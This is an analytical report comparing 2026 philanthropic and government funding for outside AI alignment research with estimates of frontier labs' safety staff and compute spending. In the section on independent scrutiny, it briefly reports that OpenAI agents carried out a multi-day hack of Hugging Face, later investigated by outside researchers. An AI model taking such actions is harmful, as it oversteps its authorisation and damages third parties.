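# Outside funding for AI alignment research compared with what frontier labs spend on safety

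## What is being compared, and what it means for money to be the limit

AI alignment research is scientific work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The companies that train the most capable models fund much of it, using their own staff and computers. Governments and philanthropies also fund it in universities, non-profit institutes and small independent groups. Comparing the two sums requires deciding what to count in each. Whether the outside sum is too small depends on what another dollar would buy, which in turn depends on what the research needs besides money.

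### Labs, alignment research and outside funding

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* covers five: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. These companies divide their computing power, or compute, between developing models and running them for customers. Research compute is the part used to develop models and run experiments, and safety work competes for it with the lab's other research.

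*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes technical alignment research as looking for ways to make AI systems do what people want without causing damage along the way, and to keep people able to supervise and correct them. Policy work, computer security and training programmes may matter just as much for safety, but they are different activities with different costs. Field-building usually means spending on courses, fellowships, events and career support that bring people into AI safety.

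Outside funding means grants from governments, philanthropies and pooled funds for work done outside the frontier labs. A lab's safety spending is what it pays for the staff and compute it uses for safety work, and the total depends on how the lab or an analyst defines safety.

### Why anyone pays for research outside the labs

Funding outside researchers needs a justification, since the labs have the newest models, enormous numbers of chips and a commercial interest in products that follow instructions. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* offers one while announcing a $7.5 million grant to the Alignment Project, a pooled fund that UK AISI created. OpenAI acknowledges that labs have no comparative advantage in many kinds of useful inquiry. It says independent teams can test different assumptions and pursue theoretical ideas that fit no company's roadmap. It also argues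 that today's dominant methods may not scale to more capable systems, in which case the useful research will be work that did not depend on them.

Some arithmetic shows why that last reason matters. Suppose five teams each have a one-in-five chance of solving a problem. If all five rely on the same assumption, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of success stays at 20 percent. If their approaches are fully independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. Real research programmes fall somewhere in between, but a funder can move them towards the higher figure by backing people who start from different assumptions. For example, UK AISI reports that Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT have a grant to apply the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI systems.

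Independence also matters for scrutiny, a point OpenAI's statement does not discuss. A lab that studies its own models decides which findings to publish, and some findings are bad for business. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), an update from the large philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gives an example of outside scrutiny. After OpenAI agents carried out a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the chief scientist of the non-profit Redwood Research helped run an independent investigation.

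There is also the ordinary economic case for subsidising research. Every lab can use a published method, including those that paid nothing for it, so no single company has reason to spend as much on it as it is worth to everyone. In economists' terms, the social return on research exceeds the private return. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, calls that the conventional wisdom, but raises a difficulty with acting on it that bears directly on alignment funding.

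OpenAI has a stake in how the work is divided. Its statement assigns research that depends on frontier models and heavy compute to the labs, and describes that research as closely tied to building and releasing products. It leaves exploratory and conceptual research to outsiders. People disagree about whether outsiders should settle for that part.

### What goes into each sum

Four accounting choices change the result of any comparison, in some cases by a factor of two or more.

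Differences in how safety is defined distort the comparison most. When Anthropic published figures on its research compute in September 2026, it counted alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluations as safety work, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026). It counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability compute, which made the safety figure conservative, as Soni reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, use a stricter definition, under which any compute that improves capabilities at all is capabilities compute, however much it also helps safety.

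Dean and Larsen also give a disclosure for an imaginary lab, which shows how much safety's share of compute depends on how it is calculated. The lab uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research and development, 4 percent for other research and development, and 4 percent for safeguard classifiers, which are programs that watch for misuse by customers. The rest serves customers or sits idle. If the non-capabilities research counts as safety work, safety takes 4 percent of total compute, or 8 percent with the classifiers included. Without the classifiers, safety takes about 6 percent of research and development compute.

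Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, regard the boundary of capabilities work as too fuzzy for a perfect classification and prefer to err by counting too much work as capabilities. That makes sense for their purpose, which is to slow AI progress by limiting compute, because a loose definition would give companies a loophole. A budget comparison has no such reason to lean one way, so it is better to report a range. Compute is also an imperfect measure of total safety effort. As Infobae notes, safety research usually needs less compute than training large models does, so safety may make up a smaller share of a lab's compute than of its staff.

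Grant totals have the same problem. Coefficient Giving publishes one figure for technical safety, security and field-building together. Comparing that figure with a lab's spending on its alignment team alone would make outside funding look too large, while comparing only alignment grants with everything a lab calls safety, including classifiers and security staff, would make it look too small.

The next choice is whether to count commitments, which are money promised in approved grants, or disbursements, which are money paid out. Coefficient Giving reports its yearly totals as commitments, and its grants often run for several years. Its staff recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. As commitments, both sums would count entirely toward the year of approval, but spread evenly over their terms, they come to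 about $35 million and $23 million a year. A lab's payroll and compute costs, by contrast, count toward the year in which the lab incurs them.

This would hardly matter if funding were steady, because payments from old grants would make up for new money not yet spent, but it matters a great deal when funding is growing fast. Suppose commitments double each year, from 1 to 2 to 4, and every grant pays out in equal parts over three years, starting in the year it is committed. In the third year funders commit 4, but grantees receive only (1 + 2 + 4) ÷ 3, or about 2.3. Counting commitments would then overstate that year's outside research budget by about 70 percent.

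Some support is not cash. On top of grants, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* offers researchers cloud computing, expert advice and credits for using commercial models. Credits cost the giver less than their list price if the chips would otherwise have stood idle. Adding them to a dollar total at list price, and then comparing that total with what labs pay for their own compute, mixes list prices with actual costs.

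Finally, the same dollar can be counted twice. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running table of who gives what, warns that some money may appear in more than one row when one funder gives to another. If a foundation gives $1 million to a regranting fund, which passes it to a researcher, the rows add up to $2 million even though the researcher receives $1 million. The bulletin also puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total about 14 percent above the figure Coefficient itself published, perhaps because the two figures cover different kinds of grants.

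OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project pays for outside work through a pooled fund, so it belongs with outside funding, and an analyst must leave it out of OpenAI's safety spending. Fellowships that a lab runs directly are harder to assign to either category. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes programmes that offer funding, mentorship and compute to people who are not regular staff, some of whom join a lab's research teams for several months.

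### When another million helps and when it does not

Suppose each year-long project in a research group needs a researcher paid $150,000, compute costing $50,000, and a quarter of an experienced mentor's time. A separate budget covers the mentors' pay, so each project costs the group $200,000. Each mentor can supervise four projects. The number of projects the group can run in a year is the smaller of its cash divided by $200,000 and its number of mentors multiplied by four.

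Take two such groups, each with $2 million a year. One has five mentors and the other has two.

| Projects per year | Group with five mentors | Group with two mentors |
|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 10 | 8 |
| With an extra $1 million | 15 | 8 |
| With one extra mentor | 10 | 10 |
| With both | 15 | 12 |

Money is the binding constraint in the five-mentor group, meaning that more money would raise output most at present, while more of the other inputs would add little. Another million dollars would pay for five projects, whereas a sixth mentor would not add any. The two-mentor group already has $400,000 it cannot use, so another million would also go unused. A third mentor would let it start two projects at once, which would use up the cash and make money the limit.

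Absorptive capacity is how much more money an organisation or field can spend well within a given period. In the example, the five-mentor group could absorb another $2 million a year before its mentors reached capacity, while the two-mentor group could absorb no more.

The idea of a binding constraint comes largely from development economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) objected to giving poor countries long lists of reforms and advised them to find the few obstacles whose removal would do most for growth. In their model each obstacle has a multiplier, written λ, which measures the direct gain in welfare from easing it slightly. The multiplier falls to zero when the obstacle no longer binds. The size of an obstacle is a poor guide to its λ. They point out that a country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily and still gain almost nothing by abolishing the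 tax if firms see few investments worth borrowing for. Similarly, alignment research may be short of grants and still gain little from more of them.

Hausmann and colleagues point out that easing one constraint can make another worse, and that sometimes the harm exceeds the gain. This applies to research too. In practice, a mentor doesn't stop at four projects, so if the two-mentor group receives a million dollars, it may well hire five more juniors anyway. Each of the thirteen projects would then get less supervision, even though a count of projects would make the grant look successful.

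### Buying a way out of a shortage of people

So far the number of mentors has been fixed, but a group with money to spare can offer a higher salary to attract another. Suppose the two-mentor group receives its extra million and now has $1.4 million that its current projects do not need. If $400,000 a year is enough to attract a third mentor from elsewhere, the group can fund four more projects with what remains, almost as many as the extra million funded in the group that was short of money. If the mentor costs $1 million, the group can fund two more projects, and if the mentor costs $1.4 million, it can fund none.

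Money and talent are therefore not fully separate limits, because an organization that can't hire enough people at one salary might be able to at a higher one. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for larger budgets, partly so that they can pay more to compete for top talent.

Higher pay also goes to people who would have done the work anyway. If the two existing mentors earn $250,000 and insist on matching the newcomer's $400,000, the group loses another $300,000 and can add only three projects. Goolsbee found the same problem in American research policy. Most research spending is salaries, and the supply of scientists is inelastic, meaning that higher pay brings in few extra people, so a large part of any new government money ends up as higher wages. If a 10 percent rise in pay brings in only 2 percent more researchers, the wage bill goes up by about 12 percent, and roughly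 five-sixths of the increase pays for the raise. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand*, argued that the United States had subsidised demand for scientists and engineers without asking whether its universities would train more of them.

Alignment funders may face better odds than that, at least for a while, because outside groups employ a small share of the world's AI researchers and can recruit from the labs and neighbouring sciences without waiting for a new generation to graduate. What the field gains depends on where the recruits come from. Hiring a mentor from another outside group only moves the shortage to that group. Hiring one from a lab's safety team makes outside research larger and the lab's smaller, which may be worth paying for if the aim is independence, but it does not add to alignment research overall. Hiring someone from capabilities work or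 physics does. Training new mentors is slower, and money spent on it this year will not increase the supervision available this year.

Four answers to the question of what limits outside research now have serious support. The first and simplest is money, on the view that capable groups could do more good work with larger budgets. Coefficient Giving evidently believed this when it made its largest AI safety grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. The second is grantmaker capacity, the staff time available to find, investigate and approve grants. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* states this view outright in its title. The third is a shortage of experienced researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about hiring, reports plenty of promising junior researchers but too few experienced ones to guide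 them. The fourth is frontier access, meaning permission and means to study the newest models beyond ordinary customer use, including their weights (the numbers set during training), internal activations, training data or unreleased versions. Researchers need a lab's consent for this as well as a grant.

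## How much governments and philanthropies give

More than half of the money for AI safety work outside the labs comes through Coefficient Giving. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 across technical safety, security and field-building, and in September 2026 its staff expected that year's total to pass $1 billion. About a dozen smaller private funders supply most of the rest, and governments give far less. Several of the smaller private funders publish targets instead of lists of grants.

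### Coefficient Giving

Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Its AI commitments doubled from 2024 to 2025 and are on course to nearly triple in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Coefficient says it is hurrying because its staff now think that AI powerful enough to transform society may arrive within a few years. They also expect other rich donors to enter the field soon, and want research organisations to be large enough by then to use the money well. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Good Ventures, its main funder, is also eager to give faster, and Coefficient was already preparing in March for larger growth in 2027 and 2028.

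Coefficient's public grants database gives different totals, too high for one year and too low for the next. Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects in public, takes the 2025 figure in its *AI safety funder bulletin* from two of Coefficient's funds. That year's totals are $324.3 million for the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and $85.0 million for the GCR Opportunities Fund (for global catastrophic risks). Their sum, $409 million, probably exceeds Coefficient's own figure because catastrophic risks include more than AI and the first fund may include policy grants that Coefficient left out.

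The database is far behind on 2026 grants. By mid-October the two funds had listed $287 million between them, less than Coefficient committed in August. The missing grants include $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research and $10 million for an institute that the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Adding those three brings the traceable total to about $527 million. Coefficient's own statement is the only evidence for the other half of the projected $1 billion.

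Old entries also change, so copies of the database made in different months can show different totals for the same year. In the second half of September 2026, the GCR Opportunities Fund's total for 2025 fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because staff had redated some grants or moved them to other categories.

The $1 billion figure for AI is also hard to reconcile with reports of Coefficient's total giving. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, put the expected total for 2026 at $2 billion across all causes. About half of that is allocated to global health charities, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. The remaining $1 billion would have to cover AI, farm animals and more than $150 million of biosecurity grants. The $2 billion estimate may have been out of date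 after the burst of grants in August, or it may count payments while the AI figure counts multi-year commitments in full.

### The other private funders

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that holds a large stake in OpenAI, gave almost nothing to AI safety until 2026. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) puts its total giving in 2024 at about $7.6 million, including $1 million for an AI safety fund and $950,000 for research at the University of California, Berkeley. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports about $41 million in grants for 2025. However, $40.5 million of that seems to have gone to 208 community organisations, so the bulletin's entry of zero for AI safety that year looks right.

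In June 2026 the foundation announced that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, names four areas in *Resilience in the age of AI*: biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effect on young people. Only model safety overlaps with alignment research. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving technical alignment, and that he and his colleagues now regard it as one part of a larger problem. The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates the year's total at $250 million, but by 1 November the foundation had not published a list of recipients. If the four areas received equal shares, model safety would get about $33 million of the lower figure or $63 million of the higher one.

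The foundation's better-known totals are much larger but mostly irrelevant to alignment funding. The newsletter Sources reported $100 million for work on Alzheimer's disease and $250 million for research on the economy. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes another $50 million for 163 community, arts and journalism non-profits.

Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and moves most of its money by recommending grants to them. According to a staff member, it directed more than $60 million to AI in 2025, over twice as much as in 2024. The bulletin's figure of $200 million for 2026 comes from recruitment material that Longview has since taken down. In a later job advertisement, Longview said only that 2026 would be substantially bigger.

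Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, plans to give up to $100 million in 2026 across all the causes it supports, including animal welfare. The year before, it gave about $30 million for AI. Astralis, which pools money from donors in several countries, had raised more than $60 million by August and aimed for about $100 million by December. In its job advertisement, Astralis wrote of "mobilising" the money and set a goal of $100 million in grants for 2027, so some of the 2026 figure may be money raised but not yet granted.

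The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is easier to check, because it publishes what it recommends. Its yearly totals were $41 million in 2024, $35 million in 2025 and $64 million in 2026. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, used to be its only funder, but in the main 2026 round he is paying $34 million and Moskovitz $29 million. Lightcone Commons, a newer scheme with a similar method, expected to grant about $45 million in its first round but had not published results by November. One recipient, the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, announced an award of $275,000, so not all of this money goes to AI safety research.

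The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which tries to fill urgent gaps quickly, publishes no yearly accounts. The bulletin puts its 2026 giving at $40 million, based on private communications. *Trace*, a database also published by Manifund, lists $25 million, most of it from a single lump estimate. Manifund warns that such entries are guesses for funders that do not report.

Schmidt Sciences, the research foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gave $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025. The bulletin's figure of $20 million for 2026 is an estimate, because by November the foundation had not named winners for any of that year's three calls for proposals.

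The table gives these figures in millions of dollars. The "as listed" column uses the bulletin's figures. The cautious column keeps Coefficient's projection but replaces the less certain entries. It uses the $130 million from June for the OpenAI Foundation, the sum raised by August for Astralis, and the lower estimate for AISTOF. It keeps Longview, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences at their 2025 levels.

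| Funder | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 as listed | 2026 cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 168 | 351 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 2 | 0 | 250 | 130 |
| Longview Philanthropy | under 30 | 60 | 200 | 60 |
| Macroscopic | unknown | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| Astralis | unknown | unknown | 100 | 60 |
| SFF | 41 | 35 | 64 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| AISTOF | unknown | 15 | 40 | 25 |
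| Schmidt Sciences | unknown | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Four smaller funders | 6 | 7 | 33 | 14 |
| Total | about 247 | 508 | 1,852 | 1,438 |

The four smaller funders are BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also gives small grants; the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin; Manifund itself; and the Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August 2026. Only the Long-Term Future Fund has a figure for 2024. This and the other gaps make the 2024 total too low, so growth since then looks somewhat faster than it was.

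Whether funding has become more diverse depends almost entirely on forecasts. Coefficient's share drops from 69 percent in 2025 to 54 percent in the listed figures for 2026, but it is 70 percent in the cautious column.

### From the listed total to a broad and a narrow one

Known double counting adds at most $16 million, less than 1 percent of the listed total. BlueDot's expected $11 million partly repeats Coefficient's money, because Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million in 2025 and later handed it a grant programme with funds to run it. AISTOF made about $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund, and the closing Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons. The overlap could be larger if some of the donors Longview advises give through other funds in the table, but nobody has published enough to measure this.

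Forecasts affect the total much more, as replacing them with cautious figures lowers it by about $400 million. A reasonable broad total for private AI safety funding in 2026 is therefore $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion. This includes commitments and covers nearly everything that funders call AI safety, including governance, security and training.

Technical alignment research gets much less, but the amount is partly guesswork because Coefficient does not publish a split. Its grants to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman's institute are plainly for technical research and total $240 million, so that is the minimum. A high estimate would be 60 percent of its billion. Most of the other funders lean towards policy. Tallinn's priorities for SFF include speed limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI, Astralis concentrates on governance and international cooperation, and governance is Macroscopic's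 only named AI programme. The estimates here assume that 10 to 30 percent of these funders' money goes to technical alignment, and that all of Schmidt's does.

| Technical alignment, 2026, $ million | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 240 | 600 |
| OpenAI Foundation (a quarter of its resilience grants) | 33 | 63 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| All other private funders | 30 | 175 |
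| Total | 313 | 858 |

The narrow total is therefore between about $300 million and $850 million. It depends mostly on how much of Coefficient's portfolio is assumed to count. Each ten percentage points of that portfolio changes the total by $100 million, which is more than the OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences contribute together even in the high case.

Researchers will receive less than that during the year. If Coefficient's grants pay out in equal parts over three years, grantees will receive a third of the commitments from 2026 and each of the two previous years, which is (168 + 351 + 1,000) ÷ 3, or about $506 million. If the grants run for two years, they will receive (351 + 1,000) ÷ 2, or about $676 million. Coefficient's AI grantees can therefore probably spend between half and two-thirds of the billion in 2026. The rest arrives later, so payments would keep rising for a year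 or two even if new commitments stopped growing.

The gap between approved grants and money paid out is wider at the OpenAI Foundation. By late September it had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy report cited in the *AI safety funder bulletin*. By December approvals had reached $1 billion and payments several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. Smaller funders pay faster. BlueDot had given out about $9 million by 1 November, and Manifund about $7 million.

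### Government money

The Alignment Project is the clearest example of public money for outside alignment research, although much of its funding may have come from private backers. It opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million from funders including British and Canadian public bodies, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. In February 2026, new backers including OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government brought the total to £27 million, or about $36 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, a fifth of the total and nearly half of the new money. UK AISI has not published what most of the others gave, so the taxpayers' share is unknown.

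More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed for this money. The institute shortlisted 101, helped them improve their plans and budgets, and funded 60, or about one in thirteen applicants. Grants averaged £450,000 per project, within a range of £50,000 to £1 million.

Canada's $1 million headline figure only loosely matches the grants it covers. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, describes four projects that each get $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. The total is $660,000 if none continues and $1.32 million if all do.

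Official statements disagree about whether there will be another funding round. In February, UK AISI promised to open applications for one in the summer, and the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* did the same. The project's website now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though UK AISI expects to run other academic grant schemes. The website appears to be the later and more reliable source, because it describes the £27 million as already awarded.

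The institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million of government money, and it now has more than 100 technical staff. Most of the money pays for its own people and computers, so it does not count as grants to outside researchers, even though the staff do some alignment research. ARIA, a British agency for high-risk research, set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme of research into mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do. Over four or five years, that is roughly $16 million to $20 million a year.

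In the United States, AI Forge funds university research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Two federal research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, run it with the government's AI testing centre. Its second cycle offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million each. Canada promised its AI Safety Institute 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, or about $7 million a year. The European Union pays for related work mostly through Horizon Europe, its general research programme, which has no separate budget line for alignment, so any figure would be a guess.

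These programmes come to about $90 million, counting the whole Alignment Project in 2026 and assuming twenty AI Forge awards. This includes a little double counting, because ARIA and Canada also back the Alignment Project. The total is around 5 percent of the broad private total and between a tenth and nearly a third of the narrow one. Public programmes spend most of their money on research and little on advocacy or training, so governments matter more to alignment researchers than their share of all AI safety funding suggests.

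### Whose wealth the money depends on

Funders outside the labs can still have a financial interest in them. The OpenAI Foundation is the clearest example. It received a 26 percent stake when OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in 2025, and at the end of that year it held $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more, according to EconoTimes. A 10 percent fall in OpenAI's value would cost the foundation about $17 billion, nine times what all the private funders in the table together expect to give in 2026. It could still afford to give $1 billion a year after such a fall, but its incentives are a concern because research that damages confidence in OpenAI also reduces the value of the foundation's endowment.

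Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz and Tuna were also early investors. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* cites a spokesperson's statement to The New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting from it personally. The older part of their fortune comes from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, is also a frontier lab.

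Companies also give directly. OpenAI said its contribution to the Alignment Project did not create a new selection process or influence the existing one, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. UK AISI picks the projects, and OpenAI's money lets it fund more of them. This keeps OpenAI out of individual decisions, but the fund relies on the company for a fifth of its money and so has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

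Much larger sums may follow Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026. KSL reports that the company's seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their shares to charity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company has also put 5 percent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, summarising a TechCrunch article, values that fund at about $80 billion. It also counts an estimated $23 billion in employee pledges and $53 billion in matching donations from the company, which gives three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff.

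Almost none of this money is available yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and before then pledges can lapse and the share price may fall. Employees can also put shares into donor-advised funds, which hold gifts until the donor recommends a charity, so even donated money may take years to reach researchers.

Alignment research will also compete with many other causes for the money. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the founders and staff of Anthropic, together with the OpenAI Foundation, might hold about $370 billion for philanthropy. Spending a tenth of that each year would come to $37 billion. Giving 5 percent of this annual amount to AI safety would double the listed 2026 total, and giving 1 percent would add about $370 million.

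TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the lab employees' money would go to AI safety research and to groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good. But the Public Benefit Fund's first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effect on workers, and global health and animal charities are courting the same donors. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects many newly rich lab employees to spend on American politics, and he worries that the few existing advocacy groups could not use so much money well. Campaigns for AI regulation may be a good use of money, but they don't fund alignment research.

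TNW warns that the money for examining AI companies will increasingly depend on those companies' valuations, and that a crash would cut it just when scrutiny mattered most. The first claim is hard to dispute for the expected donations, though it describes the coming years better than 2026, when most of the money still comes from an older fortune. The second is less certain, because a crash would also leave the labs with less money to train new models, so there might be less that urgently needed examining.

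In October 2026 Coefficient announced that, by default, neither it nor Good Ventures will keep shares in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. The shares will go to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that Coefficient gains nothing if its policy grants raise the companies' value. The foundation says this could apply to hundreds of millions of dollars of investments by the end of 2027.

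Coefficient's rule does not cover its donors' wealth. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and a likely channel for their donations, although its chief executive, Alexander Berger, insists that it is not the "Anthropic Foundation". Astralis is stricter and accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, from governments, or from political parties active in AI policy. It can refuse this money because it has more than a dozen donors and a target of $100 million. If Coefficient did the same, it would have to turn away many of the donors it is now preparing for.

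## How much frontier labs spend on safety staff and compute

No frontier lab publishes a safety budget, so outsiders must estimate what each one spends. The best evidence is on Anthropic, which is probably spending between $0.9 billion and $2.2 billion on safety staff and compute in 2026. OpenAI's figure could be anywhere from $0.2 billion to $1.8 billion a year. There is too little public information about Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI for even a rough estimate.

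Anthropic's stock market filing does not settle how much the company spends on safety. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the company's three main costs as serving customers, research and development, and sales and marketing. Safety research falls under research and development. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation and must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. This duty sets no minimum for safety spending.

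### Anthropic's 6 percent

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, released by Anthropic on 17 September 2026, contains the only figure a lab has published for the share of its compute that goes to safety. About 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety work, not counting work that helped capabilities as much as safety.

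Soni reported that safety work used about 12 percent of the compute for research carried out by AI itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead says that AI-driven work used 12 percent of all research compute. Infobae and Raj's *AI is now building AI* both agree with Soni, so Soni's reading is more likely to be right.

If it is, the two percentages limit the share of research compute that AI-driven work can have used. If that share is *a* and safety's share of the remaining compute is *h*, then 0.12*a* + *h*(1 − *a*) = 0.06. Since *h* cannot be negative, *a* is at most one half. If AI-driven work used a quarter of the compute, safety used 4 percent of the rest. Safety therefore gets a larger share of the compute used by Anthropic's AI agents than of the compute used by its human-directed projects. As agents take over more of the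 research, safety's overall share could rise towards 12 percent without any change in the company's priorities.

One week of data is weak evidence for a yearly estimate. Training a large model occupies many chips for weeks at a time, so safety's share of compute can change a lot even when safety researchers use the same amount every week. For example, if they use 6 units a week, their share is 6 percent during a training run, when everyone else uses 94 units, and 12 percent between runs, when everyone else uses 44. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company measured a week during a training run or between runs.

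Anthropic plans to keep publishing the figure, which would deal with that problem. It also plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and monitor these measurements.

### Converting the share into dollars

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). The 6 percent safety share applies only to the part used for research. If research accounted for a third of the total, safety compute cost about $0.36 billion at an annual rate. The figure would be about $0.54 billion if research accounted for half, and $0.72 billion if it accounted for two-thirds.

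The accounts rule out the two lower cases. Tom's Hardware found that serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion and estimated that free access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, cost at most $0.64 billion. That leaves at least $5.93 billion (66 percent of the bill) for training, research and internal use, or $6.57 billion (73 percent) if free access cost nothing. Safety compute therefore came to between $0.36 billion and $0.39 billion in the half-year. The true figure may be a little lower, because internal use includes employees running Claude for ordinary office work.

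Doubling the half-year figure could badly understate the full year, because Anthropic's compute bill has grown fast. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, according to Sacra, a firm that researches technology companies. That is more than it spent in the previous six months. Anthropic blamed its lower profit margin that quarter mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, which it buys when demand exceeds its own capacity.

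Anthropic runs all its chips as a single pool, so it is unclear how much of the short-term compute went to customers. The low case below assumes that all $5 billion of short-term compute went to customers and that the rest of the bill was split in the same proportions as in the first half. The high case splits the whole bill in those proportions.

| Anthropic's safety compute in 2026, $ billion | Low | High |
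|---|---|---|
| First half | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Third quarter | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Fourth quarter, assumed equal to the third | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Full year | about 0.7 | about 1.3 |

The fourth quarter may well be higher, because a large contract with Microsoft began in November and Anthropic expected full delivery of another, with SpaceXAI, in December. But the 6 percent is a share of computing power, and Anthropic uses four families of chips, which differ in price. If safety researchers mostly get the older or cheaper ones, their share of the cost is below 6 percent.

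Anthropic has enough cash to spend far more on safety, but chips are scarcer. The blogger thezvi calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion, about a hundred times the high estimate for a year of safety compute. Anthropic told investors that customers consistently want more compute than it has available, so any chip used for safety experiments could otherwise have served a customer or trained a model.

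Safety compute costs Anthropic more than its accounts show, because Anthropic could have used it to serve paying customers. In the first half of 2026, each dollar of compute used that way brought in nearly $7 of revenue. At that rate, the $360 million of safety compute could have supported about $2.4 billion of sales. The actual loss was probably smaller, because additional customers may pay less than the average one and because safer models are easier to sell. The same reasoning applies to the other 94 percent of research compute, which Anthropic also chose not to sell.

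Delays also cost labs money, but this cost never appears as safety spending. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic postponed training a powerful new model over security concerns. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August. A few weeks' delay could cost either company more money than a year of alignment research, but neither has published an estimate.

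### Counting people

In a Bloomberg Opinion column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated how the AI companies are staffed and concluded that the people focused on safety might all fit on one transatlantic flight. She also concluded that spending on them looked negligible compared with spending on more powerful systems.

Aircraft on those routes seat roughly 200 to 400 passengers. The closest public figure for the cost of each person comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee. That figure excludes salaries, and a company-wide average may not fit safety staff. At $1 million to $2 million each, Olson's planeload would cost all the companies together $0.2 billion to $0.8 billion a year.

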